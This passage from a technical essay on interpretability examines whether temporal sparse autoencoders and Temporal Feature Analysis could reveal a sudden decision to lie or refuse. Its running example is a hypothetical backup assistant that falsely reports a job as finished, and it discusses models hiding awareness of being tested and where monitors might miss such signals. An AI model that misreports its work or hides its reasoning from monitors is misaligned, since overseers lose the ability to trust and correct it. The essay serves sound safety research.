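| Choosing a story's ending | 7% | 0.27 |

On average, about 29% of answers had a change point. The survival rates are low because small risks add up. If 2% of the probability at every token goes to alternatives that would change the outcome, the chance of avoiding them all for 100 tokens is 13%. The coin-flip task can therefore have no change points but a survival rate of 0.20, since an unlikely alternative that the model did not pick hardly affects the path it took.

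*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with two 8-billion-parameter models, showed that much of the apparent jumpiness in such curves is sampling noise. With hundreds of continuations generated at each point, the curves became flat or slowly drifting almost everywhere, with sharp changes at a few forks. An assumption of Gaussian changes describes this kind of signal badly.

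Their method for cleaning up noisy curves first locates the forks as change points, then averages neighbouring values only within the segments between them. With 30 samples at every fourth token, this was as accurate for one of the models as collecting 3.3 times as many samples. The advantage disappeared at large forks, and at the very largest the smoothed curve was slightly less accurate than the raw data. Near forks, the error rose from 0.07 when they measured every 4 tokens to 0.16 when they measured every 16, and at wider spacings the fork was effectively no longer visible in the curve.

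The questions in both studies were unrelated to deception, so we can't assume the same rates for lies. But the results make it plausible that the backup assistant's false report could depend on one word.

### A jump in the output without a jump inside

The choice of a token can create a fork in the text without a sudden event in the hidden states. In one physics question from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, the model gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29% as the first digit of its answer, and the final answer depended heavily on which digit was chosen. The hidden state just before the digit is the same in both cases, and under ordinary sampling a random draw outside the network decides between them.

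The same could be true of the backup report. If the model gave "finished" and "failed" similar probabilities at "fourth", its hidden states there would support both words but contain no decision to deceive. A dictionary that showed nothing unusual at that token would not have missed anything. A deceptive state could still begin one token later, once "finished" was part of the text.

A sharp change can also come from the formula that converts internal scores into probabilities. With two options whose scores differ by $d$, the probability of the first is

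$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}} .$$

Suppose that $d$ rises steadily by 4 per token:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score difference $d$ | −10 | −6 | −2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Probability $p$ | 0.00005 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.998 | 0.99995 |

About three quarters of the change in probability happens between the third and fourth tokens, although the internal score changes by the same amount at every step. If the model always writes the most likely word, the output switches completely when $d$ crosses zero. A slow feature could represent the steady rise well, and might give the analyst warning before the text changes.

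A large internal change can also occur before any sign of it appears in the text. For example, features for "rabbit" switch on at the newline, several words before the rhyme itself. If a model conceals its awareness of a test, that awareness may never appear in the text.

Output probabilities also provide no general marker for the start of a lie. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) studied models told to state falsehoods, measuring the probability they gave to the words they wrote and how widely they spread their predictions. Some instructions changed these measures, but in different directions for different models.

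An experimenter testing a slow dictionary on sudden deception therefore can't select cases by looking for abrupt changes in the output, because some of those cases would contain no abrupt internal event.

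## Temporal sparse autoencoders: lasting features by contrastive training

A temporal sparse autoencoder (temporal SAE) is a dictionary in which a fifth of the features are trained to stay similar from one token to the next, and the rest can change freely. Bhalla and colleagues published the method in November 2025 and presented it at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. Their earlier paper, *Leveraging the Sequential Nature of Language for Interpretability*, proposed using the order of words to separate meaning from grammar.

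### Content that lasts and content that changes

The method is based on a simple model of how speakers produce text. They choose each word using high-level variables $h_t$, such as the topic and their intent, and low-level variables $l_t$, such as a word's grammatical gender. Bhalla and colleagues assume that the hidden state encodes both, so that $x_t = g(h_t, l_t)$ for some invertible function $g$.

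They also assume that the high-level variables stay nearly constant within a text, so $h_t \approx h_{t'}$ for any two of its tokens. Finally, they assume that the high-level variables alone can reconstruct the hidden state to within a small error, with the low-level variables supplying the remaining detail.

We can reasonably assume that a topic stays constant from one token to the next, but this is doubtful for intent. Suppose that the assistant in the backup example reports honestly until "fourth" and then starts to mislead. Its intent is high-level in meaning, but it changes within a single token. Training can sort features only by how they behave over time, not by what they mean, so a feature for a sudden change of intent could end up among the features intended for grammar.

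### The training loss

The high-level group contains roughly 3,300 of the dictionary's features, and the low-level group contains roughly 13,100. The two groups share a limit of 20 active features per token.

The reconstruction part of the loss has two terms. If $a_t^H$ holds the high-level activations and $D_H$ their directions, the terms are

$$\| x_t - D_H\, a_t^H - c \|^2 \;+\; \| x_t - D\, a_t - c \|^2 .$$

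The first term is the error when only the high-level features reconstruct the hidden state, and the second is the error when all the features do. The low-level features appear only in the second term, so they learn to reconstruct what the high-level features miss. This nesting comes from an existing design, the Matryoshka SAE.

The slowness prior is a third term, which applies only to the high-level group. Training takes pairs of adjacent tokens from many texts and shuffles them into batches of $N$ pairs. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the high-level activations at the later token of pair $i$ and those at the earlier token of pair $j$. Activations are never negative, so $s_{ij}$ lies between 0 (no active features in common) and 1 (the same features in the same proportions). The loss for pair $i$ is

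$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}} .$$

The contrastive term falls when a token resembles its true neighbour and rises when it resembles tokens from other pairs. A second term swaps the roles of the earlier and later tokens. Bhalla and colleagues average both terms over the batch and multiply their sum by a weight $\alpha$, which they set to 1.

The comparison with other pairs guards against collapse. If every high-level activation were constant, all the similarities would be 1, and the loss would be $\log N$, the same as if no two tokens had anything in common. In an appendix, Bhalla and colleagues derive a linear approximation that makes the balance easier to see. Leaving out constants, it is

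$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_{ii} \;+\; \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} s_{ij} ,$$

the average similarity of all pairings minus the average similarity of true neighbours.

Because of the shuffling, most mismatched tokens come from other texts, which favours features that track the topic. Training would also favour features for a rare lasting state, such as deception that continues for a paragraph, since few other texts in a batch would share it.

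### The price of one flip

Suppose that ten high-level features are equally active at "copied the first three folders", and that all ten stay on. At "fourth" an eleventh feature switches on, representing that the answer now departs from the log. The cosine similarity between the two tokens falls from 1 to

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{11}} \approx 0.953 .$$

In a batch of 1,000 pairs whose mismatched tokens have nothing in common, this flip raises the pair's loss from 5.91 to 5.96. If all ten features had changed at once, as they might at the start of an unrelated text, the loss would have risen to 6.91, an increase about twenty times as large.

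The price depends on how strong the new feature is compared with the others:

| Activation of the eleventh feature (others at 1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.988 |
| 1 | 0.953 |
| 2 | 0.845 |
| 5 | 0.535 |

Unlike SFA, where signal strength makes no difference, this method penalises a strong, sudden signal far more than a faint one, so training could favour a weaker version of the feature. The analyst would then see a low peak at the right token.

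Duration matters in much the same way as in SFA, because a one-token event and a 100-token state each disturb just two adjacent pairs.

The effect of these penalties depends on their size relative to the reconstruction error, which is hard to judge from the weight of 1. The published formula sums the reconstruction errors of all the tokens in a batch but averages the contrastive loss. With 1,000 pairs, the flip at "fourth" would add only about 0.0001 to the total. If an implementation averaged both, the flip's penalty would be a thousand times larger relative to the reconstruction error. The scale of the hidden states also matters, because squared error grows with it but cosine similarity does not.

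### Smoothness scores and what they measure

Bhalla and colleagues measure smoothness by the largest jump that each feature makes. For every feature that is active at least once in a text, they compute

$$\max_t \frac{|a_t - a_{t-1}|}{\|x_t - x_{t-1}\|} ,$$

where $a_t$ is now the activation of that one feature. They average the result over features and then over texts, and a lower score means smoother features.

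The smoothness score, unlike the delta value, ignores how long a feature stays on. Suppose one feature switches on once and stays on for 100 tokens, while another flickers on and off at every token. If both jump by 5 while the hidden state moves by 50, both have a smoothness score of 0.1, but their delta values would be about 0.02 and 4. A feature that correctly marks the start of a lie therefore looks as rough as one that flickers throughout the text.

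Dividing by the change in the hidden state partly corrects for this. If the whole hidden state moves sharply when a decision occurs, the feature's jump counts for less. But hidden states change at every position as the input token changes, and one new feature may add little to that change.

The scores also depend on how strongly features activate, so a dictionary can score better because its features activate weakly or because it has none for sudden events. A good score is therefore no evidence that a dictionary would show a flip.

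The comparison includes a useful control. Bhalla and colleagues also trained Matryoshka SAEs with the same 20/80 split but without the contrastive loss:

| Model and dictionary | FVE | Smoothness, high-level | Smoothness, low-level | Smoothness, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, temporal | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-160M, Matryoshka | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-160M, standard | 0.95 | – | – | 0.13 |
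| Gemma-2-2B, temporal | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-2-2B, standard | 0.76 | – | – | 0.13 |

The contrastive loss lowered FVE by at most 0.01. It made the high-level features smoother and the low-level ones rougher, but barely changed the smoothness of the dictionary as a whole. The simplest reading is that the loss mostly moved jumpy features from the high-level group to the low-level group and removed few of them.

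Three other measures of smoothness, which compare the fast and slow parts of each feature's signal, show a difference in the same direction. The clearest, based on wavelets, gave a ratio of fast to slow content of 3.85 in the temporal SAE's high-level group and 13.96 in its low-level group. The Matryoshka SAE's two groups were much closer, at 7.94 and 9.17.

Luo and colleagues got mixed results when they attempted a replication, training their own temporal SAEs on the same layers of both models. On Gemma-2-2B they obtained exactly the same scores, 0.10 for the high-level group and 0.15 for the low-level group. On Pythia-160M the high-level group scored 0.18 and the low-level group 0.11, so the features that were supposed to be slow made the larger jumps.

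Luo and colleagues do not explain the reversal. Their training differed in at least one way: they weighted the high-level reconstruction term by 0.2 and the full one by 0.8, while the original formula weights them equally. Their two Pythia scores also look much like the original pair in reverse order, so someone may have swapped the group labels.

They also measured how long hidden states stay aligned with a feature's direction and found no clear separation between the temporal SAE's two groups, which makes a labelling slip less likely to be the whole explanation. An analyst should therefore be cautious about inferring how long a feature's content lasts from its group.

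### Where a brief event would end up

Without an experiment on planted decisions, the answer is an inference from the design and from results on other kinds of content.

Smearing is the least likely outcome, because a temporal SAE has a per-token encoder.

The dictionary could still miss a rare event, as any SAE can. But the contrastive loss shouldn't make this problem much worse, because a feature for the event can go in the low-level group, which has no slowness penalty.

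A brief feature is therefore most likely to be set aside in the low-level group, although the nested reconstruction terms favor the high-level group. A feature that removes an error of $r$ lowers the loss by $2r$ in the high-level group, where it counts in both terms, but by only $r$ in the low-level group, where it counts in one. A brief feature would belong in the high-level group whenever $r$ exceeded its slowness penalty, which is tiny under the published formula. With the weights that Luo and colleagues used, the advantage is smaller, because the reductions are $r$ in the high-level group and $0.8r$ in the low-level group.

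However, the high-level group holds only 3,300 features, and a feature that is useful on thousands of tokens will usually be included ahead of one for a rare event. The group could therefore exclude features for rare decisions even if the slowness penalty were negligible.

The best available evidence comes from probes that Bhalla and colleagues trained on each group separately. They used exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and labeled each token with the subject of the exam, the question it came from, and its part of speech. Part of speech is a reasonable stand-in for short-lived content because it changes at almost every word.

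In the temporal SAE, the probes predicted part of speech about equally well from either group. In the Matryoshka SAE, the high-level group contained nearly all the information about all three labels. The contrastive loss therefore put a substantial share of the fast-changing information in the low-level group without removing it from the high-level group. A decision to deceive is far rarer than a noun, so it may not be represented in both groups as parts of speech are.

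A researcher could adapt this procedure to the safety question just by replacing the part-of-speech labels with labels for the tokens where a planted refusal or deception begins.

Results from video suggest that the free features matter a lot. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* applied a similar contrastive loss to all the features in the dictionary. The FVE fell from 0.454 without the loss to 0.320 at a moderate setting, compared with a drop of 0.01 or less in the language models. At a stronger setting, in a version with nested groups, it fell to 0.281. The features were then steadier than the video representations they described, with a correlation between consecutive frames of 0.462, compared with 0.435 for the representations. Much of the change from frame to frame had probably gone into the reconstruction error.

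The two studies also differ in their models and loss settings, so the free features may not account for the whole difference. The video dictionaries still retained useful information. A probe trained to classify clips into 174 hand actions was 19.1% accurate with a standard SAE and 20.2% accurate with the moderate contrastive version. Applying a running average to the standard SAE's features after training instead reduced accuracy to 7.1%.

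The result did not hold at a middle layer of the network, where contrastive training reduced the probe's accuracy from 11.3% to 2.4%. Bhalla and colleagues tested only one layer in each of their language models, so it is unknown whether a temporal SAE would do similarly poorly at some of the other layers.

### Comparing tokens further apart

The penalty on brief content also depends on which tokens the loss compares. In one variant, Bhalla and colleagues paired each token with a randomly chosen token up to 24 positions earlier, instead of with its immediate neighbour.

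We can work out how this changes the price of a feature by counting the pairs in which it is active at one token and inactive at the other. For a run of $L$ active tokens and a distance of $r$ tokens, there are $2\min(r, L)$ such pairs. Dividing by $L$, and averaging over distances from 1 to 24 for the variant, gives the number of mismatches per active token:

| Length of run | Adjacent tokens | Tokens 1 to 24 apart |
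|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 tokens | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| 10 tokens | 0.20 | 1.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The penalty for a one-token event is the same either way. But with distant pairs, the penalty per active token for a ten-token state is four fifths of that for a one-token event, up from a tenth. A deceptive state that lasted from "fourth" to the end of the backup report would lose most of the advantage of lasting longer.

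Bhalla and colleagues tested this variant and three others on Pythia-160M. They measured the accuracy of probes that could use only five features, and report the change from the normal temporal SAE:

| Variant | Subject | Which question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant pairs | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Half of the features high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| A tenth of the features high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
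| Squared penalty instead of contrastive loss | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

Comparing distant tokens made it easier to tell which question a token came from but harder to tell its part of speech. Enlarging the high-level group had nearly the same effect. The loss of brief content was about as large as the gain in lasting content. This is the most direct measurement of that trade-off in a language-model dictionary.

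FVE did not change with distant pairs and fell by only 0.01 with the larger group. The dictionaries therefore reconstructed the hidden states about as well as before, and the information about parts of speech may have been spread over more features instead of disappearing. An analyst who looks at a handful of features at a time could miss it even so. The table reports no margins of error, so small differences in it mean little.

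The last variant is the closest to SFA. It replaces the contrastive loss with a penalty on the squared change in the high-level activations, without comparing against other texts. Surprisingly, its high-level features were rougher, with a smoothness score 0.07 higher than the normal version's. The share of features that were ever active rose by 0.06, so there was no sign of the mass inactivity that a plain slowness penalty can cause. The penalty may have been too weak to have much effect, which would also explain why FVE rose slightly.

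### Switching at the boundary between texts

Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated passages to see how the features behave over a longer stretch of text. One sequence contained a biology question, a letter written by Charles Darwin in 1832, part of the Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm* and a question about abstract algebra. They plotted the eight most active features of the Gemma-2-2B temporal SAE at every token.

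Different features switched on and off at the passage boundaries, and their activations were fairly steady within each passage, though in the biology question they rose and fell with each multiple-choice option. The most active features of the other dictionaries fluctuated from token to token or stayed on through all four passages.

This is good evidence that a temporal SAE can show a lasting state that begins abruptly. The case is favourable, though, because the subject, style and vocabulary all change together at a boundary, which can cause many features to switch. When a model starts to lie mid-sentence, the subject and style stay the same, and perhaps only one feature changes.

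The plots were also unlikely to show a brief event. They include only the eight most active features across a whole sequence, which favours features that stay on for long stretches, so a feature active at only one token would probably be left out.

Some features stayed active in later passages unrelated to them. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model retains some of the earlier context and that the temporal SAE detects it. The encoder has no memory of its own, so the trace of that context must have been in the later hidden states. The contrastive loss may also have steered the high-level features towards such traces, because detecting them makes feature activations more similar across neighbouring tokens.

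This would make the end of a state harder for a safety analyst to locate than its beginning. A feature for deception could still be active after the assistant starts telling the truth again. If a conversation contained two lies, leftover activity from the first could also hide the start of the second.

Bhalla and colleagues propose using these features as "state trackers" to detect significant changes in a model's behaviour. The spliced texts support this for changes of subject. A change in behaviour without a change of subject would be a harder test.

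### Averages over whole responses

The paper's main safety-related application uses a dataset that Anthropic built to train models to be helpful and harmless. Each entry contains two responses to the same conversation and records which one a human rater preferred. Bhalla and colleagues averaged every feature's activation over each response, then looked for the features with the largest average difference between rejected and preferred responses in the first 1,000 entries.

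Several of the top features were clearly relevant, including ones for crime, violent or aggressive behaviour, and etiquette. Others, such as "legal and formal language" and "transition words and phrases", reflected a flaw in the data, which is that rejected responses were longer than preferred ones (49 tokens on average, versus 38). This happened because raters often had to choose between a long harmful answer and a short, useless one. The Matryoshka SAE mostly returned features with no obvious connection to the data, such as one for bicycle components.

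The temporal SAE was useful here because harmful subject matter tends to run through an entire response. Averaging activations over each response would have hidden most brief events, whichever dictionary supplied the features. For example, a feature with an activation of 5 at a single token of a 49-token response has an average of 0.10. If this happens in one rejected response out of ten, and never in a preferred one, the difference over the dataset is 0.01. The fifteenth feature on the published list has a difference of 0.043, so this feature would not appear. A feature that stayed at 5 throughout the response would make the list even if it occurred in only one rejected response out of a hundred.

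Brief features can still reach the list if they recur often enough. The feature for the word "the" came eleventh.

The study also measured what the responses were about, not how a model decided to write them, because Gemma-2-2B only read responses already in the dataset. A feature for crime shows that the text mentions crime, whether the text gives instructions or refuses to.

Steering experiments also favor lasting features. Bhalla and colleagues strengthened 30 features, one at a time, while the model wrote. High-level features changed the subject of the text without making it incoherent, whereas features from other dictionaries often made the model repeat the same tokens. As Bhalla and colleagues point out, steering usually keeps a feature active over a whole sequence, which is normal for a lasting feature. Such prolonged activity is highly abnormal for a feature that marks a single moment.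 A researcher who kept only the features that steer well could therefore discard the one that triggers a refusal.

### Other data and later uses

The dictionaries in these experiments were trained on the Pile, a collection of web pages, books, code and academic papers. Chat templates are rare there, so these dictionaries may have no feature for the decision to refuse, regardless of their slowness prior. Bhalla and colleagues also trained a temporal SAE on the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for a fifth of the usual number of steps. They report only that its features grouped exam questions in a similar way.

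*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) later used a temporal SAE to study mathematical reasoning in reinforcement learning, where a model earns a reward for each correct answer. It tracked which features became more active on words typical of reasoning as training went on. Of these features, 35 emerged only with training on hard problems, five only with easy problems, and four only with medium ones.

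Some of the features that hard problems strengthened responded to very local patterns, such as the letters that name points in a geometry problem. So temporal SAEs learn features for single tokens when those tokens are common in the data. But the study's formula for reconstructing a hidden state uses only the high-level features, and one of its training methods averages feature activity over whole sentences. If researchers used either approach for safety monitoring, they could miss a brief decision or dilute its signal.

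In one test on a safety-relevant event, Luo and colleagues include the temporal SAE as a baseline for detecting prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. The test measures how long a signal remains readable after the injected text ends, so it favours lasting features by design.

A dictionary can use information from several tokens and still be good at finding sudden changes. *Crosscoding Through Time* introduces a different architecture, temporal crosscoders, which look for features across sequence positions instead of one position at a time. They detected backtracking, where a reasoning model abandons one line of thought and tries another, at a 40% higher rate than conventional SAEs. Backtracking is abrupt, but it is usually visible in the model's text, and a model that had just decided to deceive would have reason to keep that decision out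 of its text.

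## Temporal Feature Analysis: separating the predictable from the new

Temporal Feature Analysis is a dictionary method that splits each hidden state into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new. Lubana and colleagues released it in November 2025, the same month as the temporal SAE of Bhalla and colleagues, and presented it at ICLR in 2026. They call it "Temporal SAE" in the conference paper, but the two methods have little in common. The slow features in Temporal Feature Analysis come from an attention layer that looks up earlier tokens, and its loss has no term that penalises change.

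### What an ordinary SAE assumes about time

The method grew out of a proof about ordinary SAEs. Training an SAE minimises a sum in which each token contributes its own reconstruction error and its own sparsity penalty $R$, with a weight $\beta$:

$$\sum_t \|x_t - D a_t\|^2 \;+\; \beta \sum_t R(a_t) .$$

We can read this loss as a negative log-probability, so that a low loss means a high probability. The reconstruction error then describes how likely the hidden states are, given the features. The sparsity penalty describes how likely the features were before anyone looked at the data, which is the prior. Since the exponential of a sum is a product, the prior is

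$$P(a_1, \dots, a_T) \;\propto\; \prod_t e^{-\beta R(a_t)} .$$

If a joint probability splits into one factor per token, the tokens are independent under it. The factors also have the same form, so the prior is the same at every position. For SAEs that keep a fixed number of features instead of using a penalty, Lubana and colleagues rewrite the limit as a constraint that is also a sum over tokens, and the same result follows.

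A trained SAE's features can still persist if the hidden states do, but the loss doesn't reward persistence. A feature active on ten consecutive tokens incurs the same penalty as one active on ten scattered tokens. Values that are independent from token to token have a delta value of 2, about the same as an isolated one-token event. An ordinary SAE's prior therefore suits brief events and fits lasting states poorly, while slow feature analysis has the opposite bias.

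The prior also implies that a similar number of features are active at every position. But in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, Lubana and colleagues found that the number of directions in which hidden states vary grows steadily as a text goes on. Shuffling the tokens within each text removed this growth.

A fixed budget could therefore become too small later in a text. They prove that if the hidden states around some point vary in more directions than the SAE has active features, an accurate SAE must use different sets of features for almost identical states, because no single set could cover all the directions.

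A standard SAE can therefore show features switching on and off when the hidden state has barely changed. If the standard SAE shows a jump that a slow dictionary does not, the jump may be an artefact of the standard SAE. An experimenter would have to check the raw hidden states to tell whether it is.

### How much the context explains

To measure how strongly hidden states depend on their context, Lubana and colleagues looked for the weighted sum of earlier hidden states that came closest to the current one. With 500 tokens of context, these sums accounted for up to 80% of the variance.

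This is less impressive than it sounds, because the calculation uses the current hidden state to choose the weights. If a list of 2,304 numbers varied equally in every direction, 500 random directions would capture about 22% of its variance. With 2,304 linearly independent earlier states, the figure would be 100%, however surprising the current token was.

A version of Temporal Feature Analysis with only the predictable part better shows how much a trained network can recover from context. It explained 40% of the variance on web text and 29% on stories. Even if context did explain 80% of the variance, the computation behind a sudden decision could lie entirely in the other 20%.

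### The two codes

Temporal Feature Analysis writes each hidden state as the sum of two parts that use the same dictionary:

$$x_t \approx D\,p_t + D\,n_t .$$

The predictable code $p_t$ comes from the attention layer. This layer compares the current hidden state with all the earlier ones, gives the most relevant ones more weight, and combines information from them. The method then subtracts $D\,p_t$ from the hidden state and passes the remainder to an ordinary SAE encoder, which produces the novel code:

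$$n_t = \sigma\big(D^\top (x_t - D\,p_t)\big) .$$

Training minimises the error of the full reconstruction. Only the novel code has a sparsity constraint, so the predictable code can use any number of entries. The independence assumption now applies only to the novel code, and Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that it may be wrong there too.

The attention layer is a temporal filter, but it is far more selective than a running average. The current hidden state determines which earlier tokens the layer draws on, so the mixture can change completely from one token to the next. The label "predictable" also overstates how much could be known in advance, because it means only that one attention layer could rebuild this part from earlier tokens after seeing the current one, which is easier than forecasting it.

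On Gemma-2-2B, the predictable code supplied 74% to 81% of the size of the reconstructed hidden states, but on its own it had an FVE of only 0.11 to 0.17. The novel code alone had an FVE of about 0.65. A component that is nearly the same at every token adds size without adding variation, so most of what distinguishes one token from another was in the novel code.

The division also depends on the layer and the training run. In a layer about 81% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, the predictable code did not come to dominate as it had in the middle layers. In some other runs on Llama models, the novel code suddenly came to dominate during training, until the researchers changed how they set its sparsity budget. Which code an event lands in therefore depends partly on the tool.

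### Slow and fast parts of the signal

Lubana and colleagues tested whether the two codes correspond to slow and fast change. They took the hidden states for short stories and used a Fourier transform to separate gradual variation from rapid variation. The dividing line was a tenth of the highest possible frequency, or one cycle every 20 tokens, which left about half of the signal on each side. They then checked whether each code treated the same pairs of tokens as similar as the slow or fast part did, on a scale from 0 to 1:

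| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

The loss does not require this separation, so its appearance is good evidence that what attention can retrieve from context mostly changes slowly. Standard SAEs mix the two parts but favor the fast one.

If the backup lie is a one-token event, its energy is spread evenly over all frequencies, so only about a tenth of that energy would count as slow. If the lie is a state that lasts ten tokens, about three quarters of its energy would count as slow, even if the state starts and stops abruptly.

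However, much of the fast variation comes from the words themselves, which change at every token. A similarity of 0.75 shows that the novel code follows this variation in general, but a rare event may still not get its own feature.

### Stories, ambiguous sentences and conversations

In one short story about a baby choosing a present, Lubana and colleagues plotted the hidden states and each code as paths through a three-dimensional map and measured how crooked each path was. The raw hidden states scored 76.9, the novel code 98.2 and the predictable code only 2.8. The predictable code was much smoother than the hidden states, so any sudden movement in them was in the novel code or the reconstruction error.

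They also had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clear breaks between events. In one, two girls are counting stars when "Suddenly, Maya had a striking idea", and the text soon turns into Python code. The predictable codes were similar for tokens within the same event and dissimilar across events, so a grid comparing every pair of tokens showed blocks that ended where the events did. An analyst would want a lasting state with an abrupt onset to show up this way, but a switch from a story to computer code is an easy case, like the joined passages that Bhalla and colleagues used.

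The evidence that the novel code marks sudden turns is weaker. It comes mainly from looking at similarity grids. Lubana and colleagues also found that the novel code mostly grouped tokens by the words they contained, so a turn in the story would have to stand out against the changes caused by each new word.

A brief event would be easy to overlook in these grids. *Temporal Feature Analysis*, an interactive page by Lubana, Rager and Hindupur on the website Neuronpedia, lets users generate the grid for their own text. The grid shows the predictable code, in which a ten-token state could form a visible block, but a one-token event would be at most a thin line. Neuronpedia's pages for individual features would be a better place to look for such an event.

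Another test used garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards the wrong interpretation. In "The old man the boat", most readers take "man" as a noun until the second "the" shows that it is a verb meaning to crew. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". In the predictable code, the verb was more similar to the object than to the subject, which fits the correct reading. These similarities hardly differed between the two kinds of sentence in the predictable code, but they differed sharply in the novel code and in standard SAEs.

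Lubana and colleagues count this stability in favour of the predictable code, but it has a drawback for an analyst interested in sudden changes. Only the ambiguous sentence makes a reader revise their interpretation halfway through, yet the predictable code looked much the same for both sentences. The comparison averaged the codes over each phrase, so it could also have hidden a difference at a single token.

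The conversation test is closer to the setting in which refusals happen. It used the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public chat dataset, and hidden states from the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. Although the dictionaries came from the base model and had been trained on the Pile, the predictable code cleanly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's, which no other code did. Lubana and colleagues also plotted a single conversation as a path. The path was smooth in the predictable code, with a crookedness of about 2, compared with 25 to 30 in the novel code and standard SAEs.

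The path also stayed smooth when the speaker changed. At that point the template tokens abruptly start a new lasting state, and the model often decides whether to refuse. The code may still contain a jump that the two-dimensional map doesn't show, but an analyst who relied on such a map could miss a decision made at the boundary.

### Abrupt is not the same as unpredictable

Temporal Feature Analysis sorts information by whether context can account for it. This usually, but not always, matches how fast the information changes. In one experiment, Lubana and colleagues placed nine words on a three-by-three grid and wrote a long sequence by stepping at random between neighbours. A language model given this sequence gradually learns which words are adjacent. Although the current position on the grid changes with every word, the predictable code reproduced the grid's layout, and the novel code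 did so only partly.

The researchers replaced the predictable code's representation of the current word with that of another word. For four of the nine words, the model's next-word predictions shifted as the grid would imply. For two of those four, the same change in the novel code also affected the predictions.

These experiments did not include refusals or lies. What follows about them is inference from the design.

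A surprising flip should appear in the novel code. Suppose a deception signal of strength 1 appears in the hidden state at the token "fourth" in the backup report, and nothing earlier in the text made it predictable. The attention layer has nothing to retrieve, so the whole signal goes to the novel code. If the dictionary has a suitable feature, the analyst sees a spike at that token.

The spike doesn't show how long the signal lasts. If the signal continues, the attention layer can retrieve it from "fourth" at every later token. If the layer attended only to "fourth", it could supply the whole signal at the next token. The novel code would then drop back to 0, making a ten-token state look like a brief event. If the layer instead spread its attention evenly over the previous ten tokens, it would supply 0.1 of the signal at the next token and 0.2 at the one after, so the novel code would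 decline gradually. The analyst would have to read both the predictable and novel codes to tell a lasting lie from a momentary one.

A foreseeable decision may leave little in the novel code, even if it is just as abrupt. When a user asks for instructions to build a bomb, the refusal signal may start only at the template tokens, but the word "bomb" appears earlier in the prompt. An attention layer trained on many refusals could learn to turn such signs of harm into a refusal signal at the right moment. Training would encourage this because the predictable code has no sparsity limit, while the novel code can use only a limited number of active features. The refusal would then be in the dense, predictable code, separate from the features that analysts normally read.

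This is less likely in the published dictionaries, because chat templates are rare in the Pile and the attention layer has had little chance to learn the pattern. Training on chat data would make a dictionary more likely to represent refusals, but also more likely to put them in the predictable code. Similarly, a one-off lie should be novel, but lies that a model regularly told in recognisable circumstances would become predictable if the training data included them.

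Many decisions would probably be split between the codes. In the carrot couplet, the words "grab it" make it predictable that the model will look for a rhyme at the newline, but not whether it will choose "rabbit" or "habit". The search for a rhyme could therefore be in the predictable code and the chosen word in the novel one. A single attention layer is also much simpler than the language model, so it may fail to predict even a choice that the prompt fully determines.

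A signal that switches off causes a different problem. In the reasoning models that Yin and colleagues studied, a refusal signal stayed high for most of the reasoning and dropped at the last few tokens. The attention layer might keep supplying the signal after it had disappeared from the hidden state, which would leave a negative amount of refusal in the remainder. The novel code's activations can't be negative, so it could represent this only with a feature pointing the opposite way. An analyst watching a refusal feature in the novel code could therefore miss both the plateau, when refusal was predictable, and the collapse.

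### The cost of a dense code

A decision in the predictable code is still available to an analyst, but it is hard to find. In their 2026 paper on persistent SAEs, Luo and colleagues trained Temporal Feature Analysis with the same number of tokens and the same dictionary size as several other methods. The novel code had 20 active entries per token. The full code had about 2,660 on Pythia-160M and 3,678 on Gemma-2-2B. They then measured how much of the hidden state remained when they kept only the entries that contributed most:

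| Entries kept per token | Pythia-160M, Temporal Feature Analysis | Pythia-160M, standard SAE | Gemma-2-2B, Temporal Feature Analysis | Gemma-2-2B, standard SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| 320 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| All | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

On Gemma-2-2B, about two fifths of the variance explained by Temporal Feature Analysis came from entries outside the top 320, far more than anyone could inspect by hand.

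The attention layer also adds about 1.07 billion parameters. This makes the tool 15 times as large as a standard SAE on Gemma-2-2B and 43 times as large on Pythia-160M, where it is nearly seven times the size of the model it is meant to explain. The novel features scored lower on automatic interpretability than a standard SAE's features, with 0.78 compared to 0.87 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.74 compared to 0.91 on Pythia-160M.

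The reconstruction results conflict with those of Lubana and colleagues, who found an FVE of 0.79 on web text for both their method and the best standard SAE on Gemma-2-2B. Different settings might explain the gap, since Luo and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and Lubana and colleagues say they did little tuning themselves. The code's density is a more robust finding because it follows from the design.

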